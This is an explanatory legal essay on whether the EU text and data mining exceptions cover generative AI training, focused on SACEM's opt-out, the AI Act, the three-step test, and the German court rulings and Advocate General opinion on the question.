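# SACEM and the dispute over whether the EU text and data mining exceptions cover generative AI training

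## The 2019 exceptions and SACEM's opt-out

SACEM (Société des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs de musique) is the French collecting society for music. It licenses the rights of most songwriters, composers and music publishers in France together and shares out the money among them. It belongs to the European Grouping of Societies of Authors and Composers (GESAC), which told the European Commission in June 2026 that its 32 member societies represent more than 1.2 million creators from all the arts (GESAC, 2026).

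Since October 2023 SACEM has demanded that developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, music or images after training on very large collections of existing material) get its permission before using its members' works. The developers rely on an exception in EU copyright law for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data. The exception, created by Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the 2019 directive), lets people use works without asking the owners. SACEM has opted out of it. GESAC and other creators' groups also dispute that the exception covers generative AI at all, and the two arguments are harder to reconcile than they may seem.

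### Where training makes copies

Copyright is relevant because training involves copying. A developer usually begins by collecting material, either with crawlers (programs that visit web pages and download their contents) or from existing datasets. Most of it comes from databases freely accessible on the internet, according to the French member of parliament Céline Calvez (2025), in *L'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur la culture*. The developer then stores the material, removes duplicates and converts the rest into a form that a computer can process. A song's lyrics, for example, become a string of short fragments, each with a number. During training, the computer loads these strings into memory in batches, has the model predict each next fragment, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. Every one of these stages creates copies,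 which last anywhere from a fraction of a second to years.

A finished model consists of parameters rather than files, but it may still retain a training work closely enough to reproduce it, which is called memorisation. In November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich found that OpenAI's models had stored certain song lyrics almost in full, and held that the TDM exception does not apply to memorisation, as GESAC reported to the Commission.

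European law treats the copies made for mining as reproductions, which only the rightholder may authorise unless an exception applies. A developer who trains on a protected song in the EU therefore needs either a licence or an exception. Consortium ARIANE's *Exception Text and Data Mining* (2025), a French guide for researchers, contrasts this with the United States, where courts have interpreted fair use as allowing mining for research, and with a 2018 Japanese law that permits uses of a work that are not aimed at enjoying the ideas or feelings it expresses.

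### What the directive permits

Article 2(2) of the 2019 directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of text and data in digital form to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. Both of the directive's mining exceptions depend on this definition. The French intellectual property code, quoted in Madinda's *L'exception de fouille de texte et de données* (2022), has nearly the same wording.

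The Article 3 exception applies to research organisations and to cultural heritage institutions such as libraries, museums and archives. A research organisation is a university, institute or similar body that works on a not-for-profit basis, puts all its profits back into research or has a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. Both groups may copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research. They must store the copies securely and may keep them for research, including to verify results. Creators cannot opt out, and contract terms that forbid such mining are unenforceable.

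Anyone may use the Article 4 exception, for any purpose, which is why companies invoke it. Here too the work must be lawfully accessible, and the user may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. SACEM's case rests on a further condition in Article 4(3), under which the exception does not apply if rightholders have expressly reserved the use of their works "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Machine-readable means are the example given for content that is publicly available online. Maurel (2025) points out that letting rightholders opt out of an exception was new, since exceptions such as quotation or parody ordinarily apply even if the author objects.

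France wrote both exceptions into national law in 2021. The one open to companies is in Article L. 122-5-3 of its intellectual property code. The French Sénat has observed that the directive does not specify how rightsholders should opt out. In France, Article R. 122-28 lets them do so in any form and without giving reasons. The article is quoted in *Recommandation aux adhérents* (2024), advice from the film-makers' society L'ARP to its members.

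### SACEM's statement and the question of its mandate

SACEM announced its opt-out on 12 October 2023, under Article L. 122-5-3. It intended to "restore the exclusive rights of creators", according to CMU's *SACEM formally opts out of European data mining exception* (2023). Anyone who wanted to mine its members' works or feed them into a training database would first have to ask SACEM and negotiate the conditions. Its chief executive, Cécile Rap-Veber, said the aim was not to ban AI or slow it down.

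The opt-out was a step towards selling licences. In the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *AI data mining* (2024), the lawyer Brad Spitz interpreted it as SACEM recreating an exclusive right so that it had something to negotiate with. Negotiations have been slow. According to *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?* (Loupia, 2026), the French commission that supervises collecting societies recommended in its annual report for 2026 that seven of them, including SACEM, agree on common principles for their first AI licences.

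Spitz also doubted whether SACEM had the power to opt out on its members' behalf. Members must grant SACEM exclusive performance and reproduction rights in all their present and future works, and SACEM appears to have inferred that the right to object to mining came with them. Spitz found this "far from obvious" and thought SACEM might need specific authorisation from the members who wanted AI licences. If SACEM alone may object for its members and then licenses the repertoire, the objection does nothing for a composer who wants no AI company to use her music on any terms. Spitz did not rule out lawsuits between authors and SACEM or its licensees.

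SACEM's power to opt out is easier to justify than a power to license. Article 4(3) gives the right of reservation to "rightholders", and a society that holds the reproduction right exclusively has a fair claim to be one. Few members lose anything when it opts out, but a licence commits them to a use that hardly anyone foresaw when they joined. Anne Moreau made this distinction in a comment under Spitz's post, arguing that SACEM must refuse third parties and needs the authors' express agreement before it can grant permission.

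SACEM has not accepted the distinction. In *La Sacem et l'IA*, a leaflet for members dated May 2025, it explained that it had opted out for them under the rights it held, that they therefore did not need to do so themselves, and that only SACEM could authorise AI uses of their works. French performers' societies were more cautious. Adami, which has more than 49,000 associated artists, reported in its announcement *AI* that it had consulted them and that they favoured an opt-out. Spedidam's reservation, set out in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers only performers who have assigned their rights to the society under its statutes or expressly mandated it. Some music creators also side with Spitz. In *Protecting the rights of creators and artists* (2025), a joint letter to the European Parliament, the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA) and other groups rejected authorisation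 by third parties unless creators had "expressly and knowingly" transferred that entitlement.

### How much the creators claim

Creators' groups say several things about the exceptions, and some of them concede much more than others.

The boldest claim is that the exceptions were never meant for generative AI, and that training on protected works has therefore always needed permission. ADAGP, the French society for the visual arts, says that legislators did not have generative AI in mind when they framed the rules. The signatories of the ECSA letter, who include neither SACEM nor GESAC, wrote that a democratic debate on generative AI "never took place" when the EU adopted the exceptions, and accused the Commission of broadening Article 4 after the fact. Calvez also concluded that training falls outside the exception.

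GESAC took a more careful position in June 2026. It called the directive's applicability to AI training "questionable" and added that, in any event, the directive does not cover everything developers do with works when they build and run a generative service. It wrote that exclusive rights should apply "either directly when usage goes beyond TDM exception or by ...". The second ground is GESAC's most modest claim, that even if Article 4 covers training, the works are reserved and developers must ask permission.

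On the other side, Numeum, the French digital industry's trade body, presents the exception as permitting training on protected content, subject to the opt-out, in *La propriété intellectuelle à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2024). The European Commission regards the exceptions as a balanced framework for AI, in which rightholders can use the opt-out to regain control. In August 2026, replying to a question from the member of parliament Véronique Ludmann (*Effectivité du droit d'opposition des auteurs à l'usage de leurs oeuvres*), the French culture ministry also took the exception as its starting point and insisted on strict respect for its conditions.

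In its leaflet of May 2025, SACEM told members that the law lets providers of generative AI use protected works in their data mining if they obtained access lawfully and the author has not objected. This position is very close to Numeum's. A month later, SACEM commented on a draft report for the CSPLA, the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright. Its comments, published by CSPLA (2025), mentioned in passing "réserves de principe" (reservations of principle) about Article 4 but did not say what they were. They mainly discussed the ineffectiveness of the opt-out and how to prove that a developer had used a work.

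Lawyers often hold both positions by arguing in the alternative. They argue that the exception does not apply, but that if the court finds it does, the works are reserved. These arguments are consistent because the second accepts the opponent's premise only for the sake of argument. A society that declined to opt out, for fear of seeming to accept the exception, would leave its members with nothing if a court then applied it. ADAGP openly argues in the alternative, criticising the legal framework as unsuitable while reserving its repertoire under that framework pending a thorough revision.

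This answers the objection that SACEM, by opting out, admitted that the exception covers training, but it does less to explain the leaflet. There SACEM stated, without any "if", that the law allows the use. It also said that its objection had "restored" the authors' exclusive rights, which makes sense only if the exception had displaced them. One could reply that SACEM was speaking of data mining and left open whether training is mining. But it went on to describe the mining in question as a way of feeding training databases, so this reply helps little. The leaflet is practical advice for musicians and does not bind any court on the meaning of an EU directive. A developer's lawyer could still quote it to some effect against the claim that nobody ever understood the exception to cover generative AI. SACEM's 2025 statements support the claim that its works are reserved, but at most hint that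 the exception does not cover generative AI training.

### One song under both readings

A company might copy the lyrics of a SACEM member's song in France to train a commercial chatbot, using a website that displays them with permission. If nobody has opted the lyrics out of text and data mining and Article 4 covers training, the company may copy them without asking or paying. If Article 4 does not cover training, the company needs a licence unless another exception applies.

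If SACEM has validly reserved the song, the company needs a licence on either reading, because the exception no longer applies to the song on the first and never applied on the second. It also needs one if it took the lyrics from a pirate site, whether or not anyone had reserved them, because Article 4 covers only works that are lawfully accessible. The culture ministry also lists a lawful source among the conditions.

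| The lyrics | If Article 4 covers training | If Article 4 does not cover training |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfully online, not reserved | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Lawfully online, validly reserved | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Taken from a pirate site | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The two readings differ only in the top row, and even there the freedom to copy is limited. On the Munich court's view, the exception would not cover a model that has memorised the lyrics, and every use under the exception must also pass the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions. SACEM's reservation covers only the works of its members, so a song from another society's repertoire needs a reservation from someone else. It also covers words and music but not the recording, in which performers and producers hold separate rights.

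### What the opt-out does not settle

Even if a valid reservation leads to the same result on either reading, SACEM has reason to keep arguing about scope because of three groups of copies.

The oldest copies are those developers made before SACEM's statement in October 2023. Between the French transposition in 2021 and that statement, SACEM's repertoire was unreserved, except for works that someone else had already reserved. If Article 4 covers training, a developer who copied lawfully accessible lyrics in that period owes nothing for doing so; otherwise, every copy required a licence. It is less clear what happens to copies a developer still holds, since Article 4 allows retention for as long as the mining requires and does not specify how a later reservation affects them. The ECSA letter lists retroactive enforcement among the open questions. In its comments to the CSPLA, SACEM endorsed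 compensation for past exploitation, preferably by contract, and its bargaining position is far stronger if that exploitation was unlawful.

A court might find SACEM's reservations invalid. SACEM made a public statement and, according to Ludmann, it and other societies notified hundreds of AI providers from October 2023 onwards. French law accepts an objection in any form, but a court could still hold that, for lyrics on somebody else's website, the directive's "appropriate manner" means a signal that a crawler can read. It could also share Spitz's doubts about the mandate. In either case the song would count as unreserved, and whether the company needed a licence would again depend on whether Article 4 covers training. This is a serious risk for a society whose works mostly appear on other people's platforms, and it is probably the best practical reason to keep arguing that Article 4 does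 not cover training.

The opt-out does not apply to text and data mining for scientific research. If training counts as text and data mining, a university with lawful access to SACEM's repertoire may therefore train a model on it for research, even if SACEM has opted out. If a court decides that training falls outside the definition in Article 2(2), neither universities nor companies could rely on these exceptions for training, because Articles 3 and 4 share that definition. A narrower ruling that commercial training fails a condition found only in Article 4 would not affect the university. GESAC does not object to the current research exception and asks only that the EU not extend it, so excluding training from the definition would restrict research more than GESAC has asked.

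## What the legislators meant in 2019 and what the directive says

Creators argue that the exceptions were never meant for generative AI. They have good evidence that the legislators did not have it in mind, but much less that the text they enacted excludes it.

### What the negotiators remember

Their strongest evidence comes from Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who was its rapporteur for the directive. "We never discussed AI at the time of formulating the TDM exception," he told a seminar in January 2024, according to the Society of Audiovisual Authors' *5 takeaways from the SAA Expert Seminar on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He added that legislators had allowed companies to mine for their own purposes and had not been thinking of "public usage". Paul Laurent, an intellectual property adviser to Belgium's deputy prime minister, told the same seminar that the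 negotiators of Articles 3 and 4 did not have AI in mind, and that Belgium still did not when it wrote them into national law in 2022.

Both men spoke after ChatGPT had changed the politics of the subject, at an event held by an association of collecting societies for screenwriters and directors. Voss has since taken a side in the dispute. In September 2024 he hosted the launch in Parliament of a study arguing that AI training is not text and data mining, and said the study proved this, according to a press release from Initiative Urheberrecht (2024), a German creators' alliance. His recollection is still plausible, at least about generative AI, and it matches Laurent's.

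Specialists did know about generative AI. The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Artificial intelligence must serve society and enhance human creativity* (2023) concedes that some scientists may have foreseen it but maintains that it played no part in the political debate. The legal scholar Guadamuz mentions in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* having written about AI and mining since 2012 and about what is now called generative AI since 2015. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, in February 2019, a few weeks before Parliament's final vote on the directive.

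Creators' groups have become more confident about what the legislators' silence means. *Authors’, Performers’ And Other Creative Workers’ Organisations Joint Statement On Artificial Intelligence* (Hasbrouck, 2023) quotes a coalition of them asking policymakers in July 2023 to "urgently clarify the scope" of the exceptions, which implies that the scope was unclear. In April 2024, the *Joint Statement on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the EU AI Act* said that legislators had not conceived Article 4 with large generative models in mind, and that stretching it to cover them was "legally questionable". It still asked for a debate on the terms of its "possible extension" to generative AI. The 2025 ECSA letter complained that the Commission had already broadened the exception without any such debate.

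### How companies came to have an exception

The European Commission's original 2016 proposal would have allowed only research organisations to mine works, and only for scientific research. According to Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then proposed an additional exception that each country could choose to adopt. It covered lawfully accessed works unless the rightholder had reserved them. The final negotiations made this exception mandatory for all member states, as Article 4. The opt-out was therefore part of the general exception from the start, and one of the concessions made to secure it.

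The legislators gave their reasons in recital 18 of the directive's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights or duties. The legislators observed that private and public bodies widely use mining for many purposes, including "the development of new applications or technologies". Rosati finds three concerns in the recital: mining mattered outside scientific research, a second exception should not unduly affect licensing opportunities, and users needed certainty about copies that no other exception clearly covered.

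Recital 18's drafters expected companies to use mining to build new products and set no limit on what those products might be. This makes it difficult to argue that Article 4 was a minor concession for office statistics. Article 4 does not contain Voss's distinction between a company's own purposes and public usage. The concern for licensing supports the creators' case somewhat more, because a company that trains on a catalogue of songs without paying deprives rightholders of a licence sale. But the legislators had already addressed that concern by letting rightholders opt out, so it does not show that they wanted to exclude training from the exception altogether.

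### Not foreseen, not excluded

Creators' groups often go from saying that legislators did not foresee generative AI to saying that legislators meant to exclude it, and then that the directive does exclude it. Voss's testimony supports only the first claim. It counts against the second, since people who never thought about a use cannot have decided to exclude it. Rosati's account of the drafting also contains no attempt to exclude generative AI. To conclude from Voss's testimony that the directive excludes it, creators' groups must also assume that an exception covers only the uses legislators had in mind.

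The Court of Justice, the final authority on EU law, interprets a provision from its wording, context and purpose. It sometimes consults drafting documents, but it gives little weight to intentions that the text does not reflect. In *Antonissen* (1991), a case about how long jobseekers may stay in another member state, it refused to rely on a declaration that the Council had recorded in its minutes when adopting the legislation, because the legislation did not refer to it. A politician's remark at a seminar nearly five years after the vote carries even less weight.

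A 2016 judgment about Dutch public libraries is closer to the present dispute. The Court held that EU rules on lending could cover e-books if the library lends each copy to one reader at a time. It accepted that digital books were so little used in 1990, when the Commission proposed the original rules, that legislators would not have had them in mind, even implicitly. The Commission had said then that it wanted to leave out electronic transmission, but the Court observed that this was never written into the text. The Court did check that the new practice resembled the old one, and lending an e-book to a single reader is much like lending a printed book. Whether training resembles mining as closely depends on what each process does, which cannot be determined from negotiators' recollections.

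Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General in the library case, is also advising the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he again relied on text, context and purpose, and he concluded that the exception generally covers training, according to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

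The testimony carries more weight with lawmakers, because if Parliament never considered whether songwriters should have to opt out of generative AI training, it has good reason to do so now.

### Whether training is analysis

The best-known argument from the directive's wording comes from the study that Voss helped to launch. Initiative Urheberrecht commissioned it from Tim Dornis, a law professor in Hanover, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist in Magdeburg, according to heise online's *Study for rights holders*. Dornis and Stober argued that mining and generative training are different technologies. Mining extracts semantic information, roughly what a text is about, while generative training also extracts syntactic information, or how the author put the words together. That arrangement is the author's expression, which copyright protects.

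Suppose a researcher mines ten thousand songs and finds that lyrics about divorce became more common in the 1970s. Her finding does not substitute for the songs. A company that trains a model on the same songs has little interest in facts about them. It gets a system that writes lyrics and may compete with the songs.

Nicola Lucchi, a law professor in Barcelona, reached a similar view in *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study that Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee requested. Parliament published it on 9 July 2025, according to Munch (2025) in *European Parliament publishes study on generative AI and copyright*. The study carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent Parliament's position. Lucchi finds that the legislators did not design the exception for the "expressive and synthetic nature" of generative training, and that applying it there risks distorting its purpose.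 The study also proposes "recalibration" of Article 4 and explores a move to a system in which developers need permission by default. If training fell outside the exception, developers would already need permission by default, so the proposal fits the claim that Article 4 is a bad rule for training better than the claim that it does not cover training.

Creators add that courts must read exceptions strictly, because an exception limits the author's exclusive right. The Society of Audiovisual Authors thought that this principle, together with the absence of generative AI from the 2019 debate, would normally be enough to rule the exception out. However, although strict reading can sway a doubtful case, it does not let a court add a condition that the legislators left out. The Court of Justice also held in *Football Association Premier League* (2011) that the reading must leave the exception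 effective and respect its purpose.

The definition in Article 2(2) is also unusually broad. It covers "any automated analytical technique", and its list of patterns, trends and correlations is explicitly not exhaustive. During training, a computer works out how strongly each fragment of text depends on the fragments around it and records the result in the model's parameters. Those dependencies seem to be correlations, and a program that computes them seems to be analysing text. The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion from an independent group of copyright scholars, cites the definition's breadth as support for applying the exceptions to the development of generative models.

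The contrast between meaning and expression also doesn't match how people used text mining before generative AI. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace worked out who had written the disputed *Federalist Papers* by counting how often each candidate used small words such as "upon" and "while", which reflect a writer's style more than the subject. Computer analysis of style has been a standard use of text mining ever since, and a definition limited to semantic information would exclude it.

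Only Dornis and Stober's point about purpose survives. Mosteller and Wallace's analysis established who wrote which texts. A language model's parameters are billions of numbers that hardly anyone studies to learn about the training texts, and developers want them because they can be used to produce new text. Article 2(2) requires that the technique aim at analysis "in order to generate information". The parameters can count as information if a court considers the immediate result of training, but if it considers why the developer wants them, creators have a real argument that training falls outside the definition.

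The immediate result of the analysis seems the better test. Neural translation software, which learns from existing texts to produce new ones, was already in wide commercial use by 2017. If producing text took the earlier analysis out of the definition, developers of such software would have lost the exception too, which would be strange given that the preamble mentions new applications and technologies. The European Copyright Society separates the stages in the same way. It considers commercial exploitation of a finished model, including competition with human creators, legally irrelevant to whether Article 4 covers the training.

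### Training as a chain of copies

The European Copyright Society takes a middle position. It says the exceptions can cover some of the operations involved in training, but "certainly not all aspects or stages" of a model's life, from assembling the dataset to generating an image or text for a user. Each act has to be mining and a copy or extraction of the kind that Articles 3 and 4 permit. Building a trained model into a product and generating outputs both fall outside the exceptions. The society sees significant legal uncertainty about copies that remain in a model through memorisation.

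Each copy of the song lyrics therefore raises a separate question. The exception most plausibly covers downloading the lyrics, converting them into numbered fragments and running the analysis. It would not cover a chatbot's display of the lyrics to a user, because the mining is over by then. A developer might also keep the original files for years in case a later product could use them. Whether the mining still requires keeping them that long would depend on the facts.

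Rosati reads the exceptions more narrowly. In her view, mining may be part of training but is not the same thing, and she criticised the Hamburg Regional Court for conflating the two in its 2024 judgment on LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets for AI. In *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (IPKat, October 2025), she argued that no copyright exception anywhere covers the whole of AI development. She also warned against treating all AI alike, distinguishing a tool that helps doctors make diagnoses from a service that produces songs to compete with human ones. She expects licensing to become the practical answer.

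This is close to GESAC's position that Article 4, even if it applies, does not cover everything developers do. It may be the version of the argument most useful to SACEM. If even one essential copy falls outside the exception, the developer needs a licence from the rightholders, even if all the other copies were lawful. The weakness is that someone has to identify that copy. Rosati and the European Copyright Society show convincingly that mining and AI development are different, but this leaves open whether the exception covers the ordinary copies made for training, which creators most want to bring under licence.

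### What EU institutions said later

On 31 March 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, the European Commission answered a written question about AI-generated art and artists' rights from Emmanuel Maurel, a French member of the European Parliament. The Society of Audiovisual Authors understood the answer to mean that Article 4 applies to generative AI, and objected that this put the burden of acting on creators. The answer is good evidence of how the Commission reads a law that it proposed, but it does not bind the Court of Justice. The Commission also has no special insight into what the legislators intended by Article 4, because its own proposal contained no exception for companies.

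The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is stronger evidence because Parliament and the Council adopted it themselves in June 2024, when everyone involved knew what generative AI was. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive. Recital 105 says that training large generative models requires vast amounts of text, images and other data, and that mining techniques "may be used extensively in this context". It adds that where rightholders have opted out, providers need their authorisation to mine the works.

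The reference to Article 4(3) was added late in the negotiations. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright*, written while they were stalled in late 2023, describes it as new in a compromise text from the Council presidency. Parliament's version would have required only a summary of the protected material used in training. The post supports the addition as a way to strengthen creators' ability to prevent or license training, on the assumption that training was already lawful where rights had not been reserved.

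Many lawyers think the AI Act settles the matter because its duty to check for opt-outs would be almost pointless if Article 4 did not cover training. Finding no opt-out would not then entitle a developer to train. The European Copyright Society accordingly reads both provisions as based on the premise that the mining exceptions apply to the development of generative models.

The *Joint Statement on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the EU AI Act* replied that the Act refers to Article 4 but does not extend it. This is correct, and recital 108 states that the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules. But the developers' case does not depend on an extension, because they say that Article 4 has covered training since 2019 and that the Act merely confirms this. To answer them, creators have to show that the exception was always too narrow to cover training, which depends on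 how the directive defines text and data mining.

Creators could rely more on the exact wording of recital 105. It says that developers may use mining for the "retrieval and analysis" of content, but it does not say that training is mining. On that reading, Article 53(1)(c) would govern the collecting and sorting of data, while training would still require a licence. The reading is possible, but it would mean that Parliament and the Council created an odd scheme in which developers may gather unreserved works freely but may not train on them without a licence.

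The Act also weakens the complaint in the ECSA letter that no democratic debate took place, because in 2024 the legislators had generative AI in mind and chose to build on the opt-out. It is less clear how much they debated this choice. They added the copyright duties in the last stage of negotiating a law mainly about the safety of AI products, and nobody reconsidered whether the 2019 compromise still suited songwriters.

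Scholars still disagreed after the AI Act came into force. Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, considered it "mostly settled" that the definition of text and data mining covers the activities needed to train a model, though perhaps not every copy involved, and cited Dornis for the contrary view. Six months later, a post on Verfassungsblog (2025) described an ongoing debate about whether the exceptions apply to generative training at all, which it expected the Court of Justice to decide. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, acknowledge that the prevailing view in Europe is contrary to theirs.

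## The three-step test and the answers given by courts

If training counts as text and data mining, creators can still invoke the three-step test, which Article 7(2) of the 2019 directive applies to the mining exceptions. A use that meets every condition of Article 4 must still be a special case, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. A use that fails any one of these steps is not covered by the exception. Creators argue that training a commercial generator fails the test because the generator's output competes with the works it was trained on.

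Judges have occasionally used the test to narrow an exception. In *ACI Adam* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the private copying exception does not cover copies from unlawful sources, partly because such copying reduces lawful sales. The provision itself does not mention sources. The French intellectual property code repeats the second and third steps, and in 2006 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, invoked them against a man who wanted to copy his DVD of *Mulholland Drive* for private use. SACEM could cite both judgments, but it would be asking for more than either court granted, because it would be asking a court to remove from Article 4 the use that Parliament and the Council had in mind when they told AI providers to respect opt-outs.

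### How training fares at each step

In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel held that a "special" case under the three-step test has to be clearly defined and narrow in reach. The dispute began with a complaint from the Irish music collecting society about an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The exemption failed because it covered most bars and restaurants in the United States and nearly half the shops.

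Creators can make a similar argument against a rule that lets any company copy most of the public web. But the American law did not let composers opt out, whereas Article 4 covers copying for one purpose, from lawful sources, and only until the rightholder objects. A court that found Article 4 too broad would also endanger commercial mining that creators do not mind, such as plagiarism detection.

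Most of the argument is about the second step. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a legal analysis prompted by the Like Company case, argues that the exception is incompatible with the test if it covers generative uses. It gives weight to "functional substitution", where people use AI output in place of original works, for example when a film producer generates background music instead of hiring a composer.

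When a composer loses a commission to a generated track, the track has not copied her work unless it reproduces part of it. Copyright does not protect her from rivals who learned by listening to her songs. Her stronger argument is that the developer should have bought a licence before training. The German music collecting society GEMA has offered such a licence since September 2024, and its Swedish counterpart STIM since September 2025, so unlicensed training could harm an existing market.

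This complaint could be made against every exception, because each one costs somebody a licence fee. If that alone conflicted with normal exploitation, no exception would pass the second step. Article 4 also lets rightholders opt out and sell training licences. Because SACEM has done so, the second step matters to it mainly for works copied before its opt-out, or if a court finds the opt-out invalid.

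Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, doubts that the test is much of an obstacle to mining. In *Compliance of National TDM Rules with International Copyright Law* (2022), he argued that mining does not affect the expressive core of a work and may be a kind of copying that the copyright treaties do not regulate. He wrote before ChatGPT was released, and Dornis and Stober dispute his premise for generative training.

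Creators' strongest argument falls under the third step and draws on Recital 17 of the directive. Under that recital, member states should not provide compensation for mining because the exception is "limited to entities carrying out scientific research", so any harm would be minimal. That reason does not fit Article 4, which lets companies copy for profit without compensating authors. Authors do receive compensation for private copying, usually from a levy on devices and blank media. Still, the test forbids only unreasonable prejudice. If the fault in Article 4 is the lack of compensation, a legislature can fix it more easily than a court, which could only leave the exception alone or refuse to apply it.

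### The evidence of harm

The best-known forecast for music is *AI and Music* (January 2024), which SACEM and GEMA commissioned from the consultancy Goldmedia. Goldmedia surveyed about 15,000 members of the two societies, interviewed experts and modelled the market. It estimated that AI would put 27% of music creators' revenue at risk in 2028, or about €950 million. The survey is good evidence that musicians are worried, since 71% of respondents feared that AI could stop them earning a living. But musicians cannot know what their customers will do in 2028, and the 27% estimate depends on Goldmedia's assumptions about how much human music AI will replace.

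In 2024, GEMA's revenue rose to about €1.33 billion and SACEM's collections to about €1.6 billion. These figures are only a rough check on Goldmedia's forecast, because it expected losses to build up towards 2028 and because the totals leave out commission fees, which AI may well reduce first. A later study for CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. The societies paid for that forecast too, so it does little to confirm Goldmedia's.

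The French streaming service Deezer reported in April 2026 that AI had generated 44% of the tracks uploaded to it each day. Uploading costs almost nothing, however, and few people listen to these tracks. In 2025 Deezer estimated that fully AI-generated music made up about 0.5% of streams and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that someone had used bots to collect royalties. Its figures show that the supply of AI music has grown enormously, but not that listeners have moved to it to nearly the same extent.

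### Whether training causes the harm

Even if Goldmedia proves right, a court would have to decide whether the copying caused the losses. Music generators could not exist without training, so in one sense training causes all of the harm. But leaving out any single song would not make a generator worse. A developer could even leave out SACEM's whole repertoire, train on other countries' music and still compete with French songwriters. A developer who had paid for every track could compete with them too. SACEM's members lose only the licence fee through the copying itself, and that is probably a good deal less than 27% of their revenue.

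Two American judges disagreed about the same point in June 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria thought that a model filling the market with competing works could defeat a fair use defence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup thought the complaint was no different from objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing works.

In Europe, the question came up at the hearing in Like Company. Guadamuz found one of Advocate General Szpunar's lines of questioning "particularly problematic", and asked in the title of his piece whether the case might end the "input-output dichotomy", in which training and output are judged separately. Szpunar assessed the two separately in his November opinion, as the German courts have mostly done.

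### Hamburg and Munich

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from an agency's website. LAION had checked the picture against its caption while compiling a dataset of links and descriptions for nearly six billion images. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the Article 3 exception for scientific research, as REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* notes.

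The court also found no breach of the three-step test. It accepted that people might use the dataset to train models whose images compete with photographers' work, but did not count this against compiling the dataset. It reasoned that nobody can reliably distinguish lawful from unlawful copying on the basis of technology that does not yet exist. This answers the argument about competing output fairly directly, but the case concerned a non-profit organisation that sold no images.

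Kneschke appealed, and in December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed the appeal on broader grounds, holding that the Article 4 exception also covered the download because the agency's written reservation had not been machine-readable when LAION made the copy in 2021. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The appeal judgment matters more to companies than the first one because they cannot use the research exception. But LAION had only compiled a dataset, so neither court had to rule on training a model on it.

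GEMA's case against OpenAI was about a later stage. GEMA showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in answer to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court concluded that the lyrics had to be present in the models' parameters, because ChatGPT's versions were too long and accurate to be a coincidence. The court treated their presence there as a reproduction, even though the models had no identifiable file containing a song. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

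OpenAI relied on the mining exception, but the court rejected the defence because the exception is meant for copies that only prepare the extraction of information. A developer may copy texts to assemble a collection and convert it for analysis, since those copies do not interfere with the author's exploitation of the work. A model that has memorised a song contains the song itself, not just information about it, and the court refused to extend the exception to memorisation.

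This precedent is useful to SACEM on lyrics but rather awkward on training. The Munich court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to prepare texts for a model. It did not decide whether training a model that retains nothing recognisable infringes copyright, and a song that appeared only once or twice in the training data may leave nothing recoverable. The judgment was also open to appeal. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held under British law that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used to train it.

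### The Advocate General's opinion

*Like Company v Google*, the case before the Court of Justice, is poorly suited to settling the dispute over training. Like Company runs Hungarian news portals and accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini and of reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in its articles. It relies instead on the press publishers' right, which the 2019 directive created as a separate right for the online use of press publications.

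The Budapest court asked four questions, two of them about training. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the judges to declare those two inadmissible. He found that nothing suggested Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication. The first reason shows how much a claimant needs evidence that the developer used its works. The second would not stop a songwriter or SACEM from suing over training, because an author's reproduction right is not limited to online uses.

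He still answered the training questions, in case the judges wanted his view. He concluded that developers make reproductions when they train on protected works, but that Article 4 generally permits them. Szpunar then considered the three-step test separately and wrote that it "does not call for a different interpretation". He regarded training as a special case and found neither a conflict with normal exploitation nor unreasonable prejudice to rightholders. His reading should apply to songs as well as news, because Article 4 limits the author's reproduction right and the press publishers' right in the same terms.

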